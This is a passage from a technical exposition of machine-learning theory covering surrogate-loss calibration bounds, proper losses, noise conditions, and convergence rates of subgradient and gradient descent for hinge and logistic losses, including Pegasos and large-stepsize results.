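Suppose we train the spam filter on the squared hinge, and it finds the best score everywhere except for strangers without links, who get a score just above 0. Their conditional risk is about 1 instead of 0.96, so the excess surrogate risk is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. For the squared hinge, ψ(θ) = θ², so the bound on the excess error is √0.004, or 6.3 points, while the true figure is 2. The gap comes from step 1, because all the excess error is in one tenth of the mail. If all the mail came from strangers without links, the excess error would be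 0.2, the excess surrogate risk would be 0.04, and the bound would be exact. In general, for any loss and any θ, some distribution makes the bound as close to exact as we like, so no tighter bound that depends only on the excess surrogate risk can hold for every distribution.

The bound also shows that a surrogate is consistent exactly when it is calibrated. If φ is calibrated, ψ(θ) is positive for every θ > 0 and increases with θ, so the excess error must tend to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does. If φ is not calibrated, then for some η ≠ 1/2, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign can come arbitrarily close to the lowest conditional risk. On a distribution with a single input and this η, the excess surrogate risk can tend to zero while the classifier stays wrong. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) points out that, outside two-class problems with convex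 margin losses, a surrogate whose exact minimiser is right may have no uniform transfer bound.

Earlier consistency proofs covered fewer losses. Gábor Lugosi and Nicolas Vayatis required a strictly convex, differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge loss, and Ingo Steinwart treated support vector machines separately. Researchers still rely on consistency when they extend these methods. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, Fiedler (2026) cites it to justify using the hinge loss on inputs that are themselves probability distributions, such as a patient's biomarkers known only from repeated measurements.

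### The bound for each loss

Computing ψ requires only H. For the exponential loss, the slope of C is -η exp(-a) + (1 - η) exp(a), which is zero when exp(2a) = η/(1 - η). Putting this score back into C gives H(η) = 2√(η(1 - η)), which is √(1 - θ²) at η = (1 + θ)/2. Since φ(0) = 1, we get ψ(θ) = 1 - √(1 - θ²). The table gives the four results and the largest excess error that each bound allows when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01.

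| Loss | H(η) | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 min(η, 1 - η) | θ | 0.01 |
| Squared hinge | 4η(1 - η) | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 2√(η(1 - η)) | 1 - √(1 - θ²) | 0.14 |
| Logistic | -η ln η - (1 - η) ln(1 - η) | ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 - θ) ln(1 - θ)] | 0.14 |

The logistic formula is hard to invert, but a simple lower bound is nearly as good. The second derivative of ψ is 1/(1 - θ²), which is at least 1, and both ψ and its slope are zero at θ = 0. So ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2, and the excess error is at most √(2 × excess logistic risk). The same bound holds for the exponential loss.

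With the logistic loss, the excess error reaches 0.14 when every input has η = 0.57 and a score just below 0. The classifier then predicts the less likely label everywhere, so its accuracy is 14 points below the best possible. But its conditional risk is about ln 2 = 0.693, only 0.01 above the minimum of 0.683. Near η = 1/2, the best logistic score is close to 0, so a small step across 0 adds very little risk. The best hinge score is 1 for every η above 1/2, and a score below 0 raises the hinge risk by at least 0.14 on the same data. However, an excess risk of 0.01 may be much easier to reach with one loss than with another, so the table alone does not show which loss to train on.

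### What the best score reveals about the probability

The best score under the hinge loss is 1 both for a message that is spam with probability 0.51 and for one that is spam with probability 0.99. The best logistic score is a = ln(η/(1 - η)), where η is the probability of spam, so it is 0.04 for the first message and 4.60 for the second. We can recover the probability exactly from this score, since η = 1/(1 + exp(-a)).

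*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2018) connects this to proper losses, an older idea in statistics. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that y = +1 and incurs a loss that depends on p and the label. The loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when p equals the true probability η, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. The logistic loss is strictly proper when we convert the score a to the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(-a)).

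For other differentiable margin losses, we can find the right conversion from scores to probabilities by setting the slope of C to zero and solving for η:

p = φ′(-a) / (φ′(-a) + φ′(a)).

The probability corresponding to a score a is (1 + a)/2 for the squared hinge when a is between -1 and 1, and 1/(1 + exp(-2a)) for the exponential loss. Reid and Williamson show that any other conversion is inconsistent with the loss. For example, using the logistic formula on exponential-loss scores gives the wrong probability. When the true probability η is 0.9, the best exponential score is 1.10, which the logistic formula converts to 0.75.

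The hinge has a slope of -1 at both a and -a when a is strictly between -1 and 1, so the formula gives p = 1/2 for all of these scores. Reid and Williamson reach the same conclusion with smooth approximations to the hinge. For ln(1 + exp(5(1 - m)))/5, which is close to the hinge, a score of 0.5 converts to a probability of 0.52, and closer approximations give probabilities even nearer to 1/2. So the hinge is calibrated for classification but gives no probability estimates.

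Zhang describes minimising a convex surrogate as fitting a probability to η, with a measure of distance that depends on the loss. For the squared hinge, the excess conditional risk is 4(η - p)² when the score is between -1 and 1. For the logistic loss it is the relative entropy,

η ln(η/p) + (1 - η) ln((1 - η)/(1 - p)),

which is at least 2(η - p)². An excess logistic risk of 0.01 therefore means that the average squared error of the probabilities is at most 0.005, or about 7 percentage points in a typical case. This also gives the earlier bound in another way. A score of the wrong sign puts p and η on opposite sides of 1/2, so they are at least θ/2 apart, and the excess conditional risk is at least 2(θ/2)² = θ²/2.

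Probabilities are useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If losing an ordinary message is nine times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block a message only when η > 0.9. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss for probability estimates is calibrated at every such threshold exactly when it is strictly proper. The logistic loss is strictly proper, so we can choose the threshold after training if the model is flexible enough to get the probabilities right.

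With the hinge loss, we have to choose the threshold before training by giving ordinary messages nine times the weight of spam. The slope of the weighted conditional risk at 0 is then zero at η = 0.9 instead of 1/2, so the best score changes sign there. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses a general version of this test, which Scott proved in 2012. For convex losses that are differentiable at 0, the test again depends only on their slopes at 0.

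### Better bounds when labels are less noisy

The logistic loss does 14 points worse only if most labels are nearly random. Zhang notes that in many applications they are not, and the bound then improves.

Suppose that the less likely label has a probability of at most q at every input, as in the label noise problem that Diakonikolas and colleagues studied. Then θ is at least 1 - 2q everywhere. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the ratio ψ(θ)/θ never falls as θ grows, so θ ≤ K ψ(θ) at every input, with

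K = (1 - 2q) / ψ(1 - 2q).

Averaging over the inputs where the score has the wrong sign shows that the excess error is at most K times the excess surrogate risk. For q = 10%, K is 2.2 for the logistic loss, 2 for the exponential and 1.25 for the squared hinge. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 then limits the excess error to 0.022, compared with 0.14 under the general bound. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* gives the new bound for all three losses when the excess surrogate risk is below ψ(1 - 2q). Above that value, the general bound is tighter. With q = 45%, K is about 20 for the logistic loss, so the same excess risk gives a bound of 0.20, which is worse than 0.14. For the hinge loss, the new bound is no better than the general one, because K is always 1.

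A strict limit on the noise is often unrealistic, since most problems have at least a few ambiguous inputs. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a weaker condition, which requires that the share of inputs with η within ε of 1/2, but not equal to it, is at most a constant times ε^k. A larger k means fewer ambiguous inputs. Bartlett and colleagues split the classifier's mistakes at a cutoff on θ. Below the cutoff, each mistake adds little excess error, and the noise condition limits how many there can be. Above it, the ratio argument applies. With the best cutoff, the excess error for a loss with ψ(θ) of order θ² is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk to the power (k + 1)/(k + 2). This power is 1/2 when k = 0, which imposes no condition, and approaches 1 as k grows.

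For an example with k = 1, suppose η takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often. A classifier loses the most accuracy for a given excess logistic risk if its mistakes are at the inputs with η closest to 1/2. If it has the wrong sign wherever η is within u of 1/2, the excess error is 2u² and the excess logistic risk is at least about (4/3)u³. The excess error is therefore at most about 1.65 times the excess risk to the power 2/3. For an excess risk of 0.01, the bound is 0.08 instead of 0.14. For 0.0001, it is 0.0036 instead of 0.014, so the relative improvement grows as training gets closer to the minimum. The training algorithm does not need k as an input to get this improvement.

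In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) derive bounds of this kind for restricted sets of models and for more than two classes. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) obtains the same powers from a weaker condition that concerns only the inputs where the model's prediction differs from the more likely label. A distribution with many ambiguous inputs can still meet this condition if the models considered predict the more likely label on those inputs.

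### Calibration without convexity

The definition of calibration does not mention convexity, and the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(m)) is calibrated without being convex. Its conditional risk is

C(a) = (1 - η) + (2η - 1)/(1 + exp(a)).

If η > 1/2, the conditional risk C(a) always falls as a increases and approaches 1 - η without reaching it, so there is no best score. Scores of the wrong sign have a conditional risk of at least C(0) = 1/2, so H⁻ - H is 1/2 - min(η, 1 - η) = θ/2, which is positive whenever η differs from 1/2.

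Step 1 of the proof needs a convex function, but for a non-convex loss, H⁻ - H is not always convex in θ. Bartlett and colleagues therefore define ψ in general as the largest convex function that never exceeds H⁻ - H. For the sigmoid loss, the difference is already convex, so ψ(θ) = θ/2, and if the excess sigmoid risk is 0.01, the excess error is at most 0.02. This bound is much stronger than the one for the logistic loss, but it is useful only if training can bring the excess sigmoid risk that low. On the four-point problem, gradient descent failed to do so from many starting points.

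## Minimising the hinge loss with subgradients

Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss can end far from the minimum. This does not happen with the hinge loss and a linear score, and a short proof bounds the number of steps needed to get close to the minimum. The hinge loss has no gradient at its kinks, so the method and the proof use subgradients.

### The subgradients of the hinge loss

If every input has an extra feature that always equals 1, the constant b becomes one of the weights, so the score is simply w·x and the margin is y w·x. For a convex function F of several weights, a subgradient at w is any vector g with F(v) ≥ F(w) + g·(v - w) for every v. The hinge loss of one example has these subgradients:

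- -yx when the margin is below 1;
- 0 when the margin is above 1;
- -c yx, for every c from 0 to 1, when the margin is exactly 1.

A training step subtracts a multiple of the subgradient from the weights. For an example with a margin below 1, this adds a multiple of yx to the weights, which raises that example's margin. An example with a margin above 1 leaves the weights unchanged. For the average loss over n examples, we average one subgradient from each example.

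Software has to choose a value of c at the kink. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, takes the shortest subgradient of a convex operation, so c = 0. This choice can move the weights away from the minimum. In the one-weight spam filter, the total hinge loss is lowest at w = 2, where both spam messages have a margin of 1. With c = 0 for both, only the ordinary message contributes to the slope, which is +1. A step of size s therefore moves the weight to 2 - s. The total slope there is -1, so the next step moves the weight back to 2, and it keeps alternating between the two values. The loss averages s/2 above its minimum.

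The choice of c at the kink does not affect the guarantee, because the proof uses only the inequality that defines a subgradient and an upper bound on its length. No subgradient of the hinge loss is longer than x.

### How many steps are enough

Let F be a convex function whose subgradients have length at most L. For the average hinge loss, L is the length of the longest feature vector. Training starts at w₁ and repeats

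wₜ₊₁ = wₜ - s gₜ,

where s is the step size and gₜ is any subgradient at wₜ. Let v be a weight vector within distance B of w₁. The squared distance to v changes in one step as follows:

|wₜ₊₁ - v|² = |wₜ - v|² - 2s gₜ·(wₜ - v) + s²|gₜ|².

The definition of a subgradient gives gₜ·(wₜ - v) ≥ F(wₜ) - F(v), so

2s (F(wₜ) - F(v)) ≤ |wₜ - v|² - |wₜ₊₁ - v|² + s²L².

When we add this up over T steps, every distance cancels except the first and the last. The right-hand side is then at most B² + Ts²L². Dividing by 2sT shows that the average of F(wₜ) - F(v) is at most

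B²/(2sT) + sL²/2.

The first term is large when the steps are too short to cover the distance to v, and the second is large when they overshoot. Their sum is smallest at s = B/(L√T), where it equals BL/√T. Because F is convex, its value at the average of the T weight vectors is no higher than the average of its values at those vectors. F at the averaged weights is therefore at most BL/√T above F(v), and so above the minimum if v is the best weight vector.

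Suppose that B = 10 and L = 1. If training starts from zero, the best weight vector gives scores between -10 and 10. To get within 0.1 of the lowest average hinge loss we need 10/√T ≤ 0.1, which means 10,000 steps of size 0.1. Getting within 0.01 takes a million steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of examples or the number of features. Bubeck finds the second fact astonishing, but notes that B and L may grow with the number of features.

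The step size depends on B, which we don't know before training. If we use a guess B′ instead, the bound is multiplied by ½(B/B′ + B′/B). This factor is 1.25 if the guess is off by a factor of two, and about 5 if it is off by a factor of ten.

The proof does not require v to be the minimiser, so the hinge loss of the averaged weights is at most BL/√T higher than that of any weight vector within distance B of the starting point. This matters for linearly separable data, where the weights that bring the hinge loss to zero can be very long. If the best weight vector of length 1 gives the closest example a margin of only 0.01, we have to multiply it by 100 to raise that margin to 1. Then B is 100, and the bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.1 after a million steps.

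### Steps that raise the loss

A subgradient step can increase the function, so specialists do not count the method as a descent method, as Bubeck points out. For example, F(u, v) = |u| + 3|v| has its minimum at (0, 0), and one of its subgradients at (1, 0) is (1, 3). A step of size s from (1, 0) using this subgradient leads to (1 - s, -3s). For s up to 1, this raises F from 1 to 1 + 8s.

However, the squared distance to the minimum changes from 1 to (1 - s)² + 9s² = 1 - 2s + 10s², which is less than 1 when s is below 0.2. At s = 0.1, the function rises from 1 to 1.8 while the distance falls from 1 to 0.95. By the subgradient inequality, every point with a lower value lies on one side of a line through the current point. A short enough step toward that side, perpendicular to the line, reduces the distance to any given one of these points, including the minimum.

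The proof shows that a step brings the weights closer to the minimum whenever F(wₜ) exceeds its lowest value by more than s|gₜ|²/2. In the example, this condition is 1 > 5s, or s < 0.2. With a fixed step size s and subgradients of length L, steps are guaranteed to bring the weights closer only until the excess loss falls to sL²/2. Guaranteeing a loss close to the minimum therefore requires short steps, and it takes many of them to cover the distance B.

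### Training on one random example at a time

Computing a subgradient of the average loss takes a pass through all n examples. If we instead pick one example at random, the expected value of its subgradient is a subgradient of the average loss. The proof still works when we take expectations of both sides, because gₜ appears there only in a product with wₜ - v, which is fixed before we pick the example, and in its squared length, which is still at most L². The expected loss of the averaged weights is therefore within BL/√T of the minimum, though the loss in a single run can be higher than its expected value. With 800,000 messages, 10,000 full steps require computing 8 billion margins, compared with 10,000 margins for the same number of random steps.

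If each step uses a new example from the data distribution instead of one from a fixed training set, the same argument applies to the surrogate risk itself.

The guarantee concerns the global minimum of the hinge loss and holds for any starting point and data set. It does not limit the error rate. On the four-point problem, some minimisers of the hinge loss make twice as many mistakes as others.

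### The matching lower bound

The rate BL/√T is the best possible for non-smooth convex functions in general. Drori and Teboulle (2014) proved this in *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method* for every method that moves only along combinations of the subgradients it has obtained so far. Their worst-case function is L times the largest of T weights, with a second piece that keeps it bounded below.

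All the weights start at zero, so they are tied for the largest. At a tie, the method receives a subgradient that involves only the first of the tied weights. The method can lower this weight, but the others remain at zero, and the next subgradient involves only the second weight. After T - 1 subgradients, at least one weight is still zero, so the function is no lower than at the start. Setting all T weights to -B/√T, a move of length B, would have lowered it by BL/√T. The method is therefore still BL/√T above the minimum, which equals the theorem's error bound.

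This function needs at least T features. With B = 10, L = 1 and 10,000 features, no such method can guarantee an accuracy better than 0.1 after 10,000 steps. *No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization* (2020) gives a lower bound of the same order, (BL/accuracy)², for randomised methods. According to its title, the result extends to quantum computers.

The lower bound applies to methods that use only values and subgradients of F. The average hinge loss has a known formula, so faster methods are possible. Interior-point methods use the whole formula at once, and they need barely more steps for higher accuracy. But their running time typically grows as n³ and their memory as n². For 800,000 examples, n² numbers take about 5 terabytes.

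### A squared-norm penalty and Pegasos

Support vector machines usually minimise the average hinge loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)|w|², where λ is a small positive constant. The penalty adds curvature, which strengthens the subgradient inequality to

gₜ·(wₜ - v) ≥ F(wₜ) - F(v) + (λ/2)|wₜ - v|².

If the step size is 1/(λt) at step t, the additional term makes all the distances in the proof cancel, including the initial distance B. The remaining overshoot terms add up to L²/(2λ) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T), so the average error is at most L²(1 + ln T)/(2λT), where L is now the maximum length of a subgradient of the hinge loss and penalty together. Bubeck gives a version without the logarithm, which uses steps of 2/(λ(t + 1)) and an average in which later weights count for more. Its error is at most 2L²/(λ(T + 1)).

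With λ = 0.0001 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the best weight vector has a length of at most 1/√λ = 100. Training can therefore shorten any longer weight vector to this length without moving it away from the best one. For an accuracy of 0.1, the basic theorem gives about 1 million steps and Bubeck's bound gives about 200,000. For an accuracy of 0.01, they give about 100 million and 2 million.

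The penalty changes the function being minimised, so it does not get around the lower bound. Suppose we want the hinge loss itself to be within 0.1 of its minimum, with B = 10 and L = 1 as before. With λ = 0.001, the penalty accounts for up to 0.05 of the error. Reducing the remaining error to 0.05 takes about 43,000 steps by Bubeck's bound, compared with 10,000 without the penalty.

Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro (2007) introduced Pegasos, an algorithm that combines the penalty with random examples. At step t it picks one example, multiplies the weights by 1 - 1/t and, if the example's margin was below 1, adds yx/(λt). The weights after t steps are therefore the sum of yx over the steps where the margin was below 1, divided by λt. In the longer version of the paper, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues prove that about 1/(λε) steps are enough to reach accuracy ε with high probability,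 up to logarithmic factors. In earlier analyses of random-example methods for support vector machines, the number of steps was proportional to 1/ε². The time per step is proportional to the number of non-zero features in the example, and the number of steps does not depend on n.

In 2007 the solver took less than 5 seconds on 800,000 Reuters news articles. The longer version of the paper compares it on one processor core with SVM-Perf, a specialised solver for linear support vector machines; LASVM, a general support vector machine solver; and dual coordinate ascent, which also uses one random example per step but calculates the best step size each time.

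| Task | Training examples | Pegasos | Dual coordinate ascent | SVM-Perf | LASVM | Test error, Pegasos | Test error at the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics abstracts | 29,882 | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 0.1 s | 54 s | 3.56% | 3.36% |
| News articles | 781,265 | 0.16 s | 0.36 s | 3.6 s | over 5 hours | 6.16% | 6.03% |
| Forest cover | 522,911 | 0.32 s | 0.20 s | 4.2 s | 210 s | 23.2% | 22.6% |

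The training times are measured until the objective is close enough to its minimum to guarantee a test error at most 1.1 times the test error at the exact minimum. This stopping rule requires knowing the minimum in advance, so a user would need longer to be sure of the result. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that minimising the training objective to high accuracy usually brings no significant gain in accuracy on new data. On the forest data, even the exact minimum has a test error of 22.6%, so faster or longer training on the same objective would not help much.

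### The last weights or the average

The theorem applies to the average of the weights over all steps, but most programs return the last weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did the same, because the last weights performed better in their experiments. In the worst case, though, the last weights can be worse than the average, since the last step may have raised the loss.

Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, worked out the exact worst-case error of the last weights with a constant step size. With the standard step size B/(L√T), this error can exceed BL/√T by a factor that grows with ln T. The table gives the guarantees for B = 10 and L = 1 after 10,000 steps, using their slightly simplified formulas.

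| Output | Step size | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 throughout | 0.10 |
| Last weights | 0.1 throughout | 0.36 |
| Last weights | 0.028 throughout | 0.18 |
| Last weights | falls steadily from 0.1 to 0.00001 | 0.10 |

With the steadily falling step size, the worst-case error of the last weights exactly matches Drori and Teboulle's lower bound, so there is no need to average the weights. But the schedule depends on the total number of steps T, so someone who decides to train for longer can't simply continue it.

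*Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2026) proves a conjecture by Prateek Jain and colleagues that no schedule chosen without knowing T can reach the best rate. If training stops right after a large step, the loss at the last weights can be above the minimum by about the size of that step. If all the steps have been small, their sum may be too short to reach the minimum. A schedule that works at every stopping time must therefore have a step size close to 1/√t most of the time, and on a worst-case function its error is then larger than the best rate by a factor of order √(ln T). Step sizes slightly smaller than 1/√t achieve the resulting rate, √(ln T/T), even with random examples.

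The worst-case functions for a constant step size need many features. Beretta, Cesari and colleagues (2026) show in *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method* that, with d features, the loss at the last weights exceeds the best loss so far by at most dsL². The bound holds for any choice of subgradient at the kinks, and the alternating spam filter reaches it, since its two loss values differ by s. With a suitable step size, the last error is at most BL√((2d + 1)/T), so the logarithm disappears for a fixed d. In practice this changes little. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.17 with one feature, slightly better than Zamani and Glineur's 0.18. With two features it is 0.22, and it beats theirs only after about 9 million steps. The new bound also requires exact subgradients. With random examples and the standard constant step size, the logarithm can remain even with one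 feature.

### Smoothing the hinge

In 2005 Yurii Nesterov showed how to use the formula of a non-smooth function to minimise it faster. The hinge loss equals the largest value of u(1 - m) for u between 0 and 1. Subtracting μu²/2 inside this maximum, for a small positive μ, rounds off the kink. The result is

- 0 when m ≥ 1;
- (1 - m)²/(2μ) when m is between 1 - μ and 1;
- 1 - m - μ/2 when m ≤ 1 - μ.

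The smoothed loss is never above the hinge loss and never more than μ/2 below it. Its slope changes by at most 1/μ per unit of margin, so the average loss is β-smooth in the weights with β = L²/μ.

With B = 10, L = 1 and μ = 0.1, smoothing accounts for at most 0.05 of the error and β is 10. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to each step, has an error of at most 2βB²/(T + 1)² on a smooth convex function. It reduces the rest of the error to 0.05 in about 200 steps, compared with 10,000 subgradient steps. Each of the 200 steps uses all n examples, so on a large data set 10,000 subgradient steps on random examples still take less computation. The difference in the number of steps grows as the target error shrinks, because the accelerated method needs a number of steps proportional to BL/(target error), while the subgradient method needs a number proportional to the square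 of that ratio.

In the worst case, plain gradient descent on the smoothed loss needs the same order of steps as the subgradient method. Its error is of order βB²/T, and β must grow as the target error shrinks, so the number of steps is of order (BL/target error)².

A loss whose β does not depend on the desired accuracy avoids this problem. *Linear-Core Surrogates* constructs one by keeping the hinge's straight line for margins between -1 and 1 and attaching smooth tails on both sides. With logistic tails, β is 1/2 per unit of margin, compared with 10 for the smoothed hinge above. Plain gradient descent then has an error of order 1/T instead of 1/√T.

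## Minimising the logistic loss with gradient descent

The logistic loss has no kinks, so its gradient at one point approximates its gradient at nearby points, and gradient descent can take longer steps than the subgradient method. On linearly separable data, gradient descent with much longer steps than these can reach a small loss far sooner, although the loss may rise at first. Most of the theory of these much longer steps is less than three years old.

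### The gradient and its rate of change

Let the score be w·x again, and scale the inputs so that no feature vector is longer than 1. The average logistic loss is

F(w) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(-mᵢ)), where mᵢ = yᵢ w·xᵢ.

The slope of ln(1 + exp(-m)) is -q, where q = 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient of F is therefore

g = -(1/n) Σ qᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

and a step of size s adds (s/n) Σ qᵢ yᵢ xᵢ to the weights. An example's pull on the weights does not stop abruptly at a margin of 1, as under the hinge loss, but fades gradually. It is 0.73 at a margin of -1, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

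As the margin changes, q changes at a rate of q(1 - q), which is at most 1/4. If we move the weights by a distance r, each margin changes by at most r, so each qᵢ changes by at most r/4, and the gradient does too. The average logistic loss is therefore smooth with β = 1/4.

### Steady descent

If the gradient stayed the same along the whole step, the loss would fall by s|g|². The gradient can change by up to β per unit of distance, which can cost at most βs²|g|²/2 of this gain:

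F(w - s g) ≤ F(w) - s(1 - βs/2)|g|².

With β = 1/4, the loss falls at every step as long as the step size is below 8.

This also improves the distance proof for the subgradient method. There, the overshoot term s²|g|² forced us to take short steps. Here, a step size of at most 4 lowers the loss by at least (s/2)|g|², so the overshoot is at most 2s times the drop in the loss. Substituting this into the equation for the squared distance to a weight vector v gives

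|wₜ₊₁ - v|² ≤ |wₜ - v|² - 2s (F(wₜ₊₁) - F(v)).

When we add this up over T steps, the distances cancel as before. The loss never rises, so the last weights have the lowest loss and we don't need to average. If v is within distance B of the starting point, the loss after T steps is at most B²/(2sT) above F(v), or B²/(8T) for a step size of 4. With B = 10, getting within 0.01 of F(v) takes at most 1,250 steps, compared with a bound of a million for the subgradient method on the hinge loss.

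Nesterov's accelerated method does better by computing each gradient at a point a little beyond the current weights, in the direction of the last move. With β = 1/4, its error bound becomes B²/(2(T + 1)²), so an accuracy of 0.01 takes 70 steps. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a better order than 1/T² for all smooth convex functions. Crawshaw and Liu (2026) note in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* that Nesterov's method does not need the loss to fall at every step.

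### Data with no minimum

If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up brings the logistic loss as close to zero as we like. The loss never reaches zero, so it has no minimiser and B has no obvious meaning. The bound still holds, because v can be any weight vector.

Let γ be the widest margin of the training set: the largest number for which some weight vector u of length 1 gives every example a margin of at least γ. The vector v = (ln Z/γ)u gives every example a margin of at least ln Z, so its loss is at most 1/Z. Its length is ln Z/γ. Choosing Z = 8γ²T shows that gradient descent from zero with a step size of 4 has a loss of at most

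(1 + ln²(8γ²T)) / (8γ²T).

With γ = 0.1, this is 0.057 after 10,000 steps.

Once every example is classified correctly, the weights keep growing without limit, but slowly. Each unit added to the margins divides the gradient by about e, so the next unit takes about e times as many steps. The norm of the weights grows like ln T, where T is the number of steps.

As the weights grow, their direction settles down. If one example has a margin of 2 and another a margin of 3, the first pulls on the weights about 2.5 times as hard. When the weights are ten times as long, the margins are 20 and 30, and the first example pulls 22,000 times as hard. In the long run only the examples with the smallest margins move the weights, as in a support vector machine. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights converges to u, the widest-margin separator, although the loss has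 no term for the width of the gap. With a fixed step size, the difference between the direction and u shrinks only like 1/ln T, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. Nacson and Lee, in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that longer steps, which compensate for the vanishing gradient, improve this rate to ln T/√T for the exponential loss.

### One step of size 1000

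With a single training example, x = 1 with the label +1, and a starting weight of w = 0, a thousand steps of size 1 bring the weight to about 6.9 and the loss to about 0.001. The gradient at w = 0 is -1/2, so a single step of size 1000 from there moves the weight to 500, where the loss is about 10⁻²¹⁷.

The step size limit of 8 is based on a curvature of 1/4, but the loss has that curvature only where the margin is near zero. Also, no other example here pushes the weight in the opposite direction. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, point out that examples never work against each other in this way when a training set has γ ≥ 1/√2. No two of the vectors yᵢxᵢ are then more than 90 degrees apart, so a step of any size never lowers any example's margin.

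When the vectors point in conflicting directions, a long step can raise the loss. Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, gives an example with two inputs, (1, -1) labelled +1 and (-1, -4) labelled -1. (These are longer than 1, but rescaling them only rescales the step size.) One step of size 1000 from zero leads to the weights (500, 750). The second example now has a margin of 3,500, but the first has a margin of -250, and the average loss has risen from 0.69 to 125, which would look like divergence. Only the first example now has a non-negligible gradient, and the next step moves the weights to (1000, 250). Both margins are then at least 750, and the loss is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

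### The oscillating phase

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that, on every separable data set, gradient descent with any constant step size s eventually brings the loss below 1/s. The loss may go up and down before then, but it never rises again afterwards.

The second part follows from the curvature of F. Since q(1 - q) is less than the example's loss, the curvature of F at w is at most F(w), so the curvature of ln F is at most 1. A step of size s on F is the same as a step of size sF(w) on ln F, and a step smaller than 2 always decreases a function whose curvature is at most 1. Once F(w) ≤ 1/s, the step on ln F is at most 1, so the loss falls at every step and F(w) stays below 1/s.

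The loss must drop below 1/s, because the weights would otherwise move too far. Let Q be the average of the qᵢ. Each step moves the weights by at least sγQ in the direction u. While the loss is above 1/s, Q is at least of order 1/s (if s is larger than n), so the weights advance by at least a constant times γ per step. To bound how far they can go, we compare with v + (s/2γ)u instead of v in the distance proof. The extra piece contributes at most -s²Q to the change in squared distance, and the overshoot s²|g|² is at most s²Q, so the extra piece offsets the overshoot however large s is. The length of the weights is therefore at most of order s/γ, up to logarithms. Dividing this by the distance gained per step shows that the oscillating phase lasts at most about s/γ² steps.

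After that phase, the loss falls like 1/(γ²sT), up to logarithms. A larger step size therefore speeds up the second phase but may prolong the first. Wu and colleagues balance the two by setting s = γ²T/120, which gives a loss of order 1/T², up to logarithms. They also describe a data set of two examples on which gradient descent with a constant step size can beat the 1/T rate only if the loss rises at some step.

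The argument depends on the slope of the logistic loss never exceeding 1 in absolute value. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a separable data set on which gradient descent on the exponential loss does not converge with a large constant step size.

### The limit is the perceptron

Tyurin found a simpler explanation of why huge steps work. Divide the weights by the step size and write z = w/s. A gradient step then becomes

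zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(s yᵢ zₜ·xᵢ)).

As s grows, the factor 1/(1 + exp(...)) tends to 1 for an example that z misclassifies and to 0 for one that it gets right. The limit is a batch version of the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. The batch version sums yᵢxᵢ over the misclassified examples, adds 1/n of the sum to the weights, and stops when there are no mistakes.

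A short proof that goes back to Albert Novikoff in 1962 shows that the number of steps is bounded. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction kₜ of the examples wrong at step t.

- The step increases z·u by at least γkₜ.
- It increases |z|² by at most kₜ², because the sum of the misclassified yᵢxᵢ never points in the same direction as z. Since kₜ is at most 1, kₜ² is at most kₜ.

Let K be the sum of all the kₜ. Then γK ≤ z·u ≤ |z| ≤ √K, so K ≤ 1/γ². Each step with a mistake adds at least 1/n to K, so there are at most n/γ² such steps.

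When the perceptron stops, every margin of z is positive. Gradient descent with a large enough s follows the perceptron closely, so the margins of w = sz are proportional to s and the loss falls exponentially as s grows. Once s is above a threshold, we can reach a smaller loss by increasing s, without taking more steps. Musat and Boumal (2026) proved this for any number of features and classes in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*. They limit the number of steps to 4n/γ² + 1, where γ is a margin that compares the scores of different classes. With two classes and the margin used here, the limit becomes 2n/γ² + 1.

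The logistic loss also has a limit as s grows. When we measure margins in units of s, the loss becomes ln(1 + exp(-sm))/s, which tends to max(0, -m), the linear hinge loss. That loss is not calibrated. This does no harm on separable training data, where every example can have a positive margin, but it could cause problems on noisy data.

Tyurin also trained on 5,000 images of two classes from the CIFAR-10 collection. The runs with step sizes of 1, 10 and 100 reached perfect training accuracy soonest and had the highest losses along the way.

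### How long the oscillation lasts

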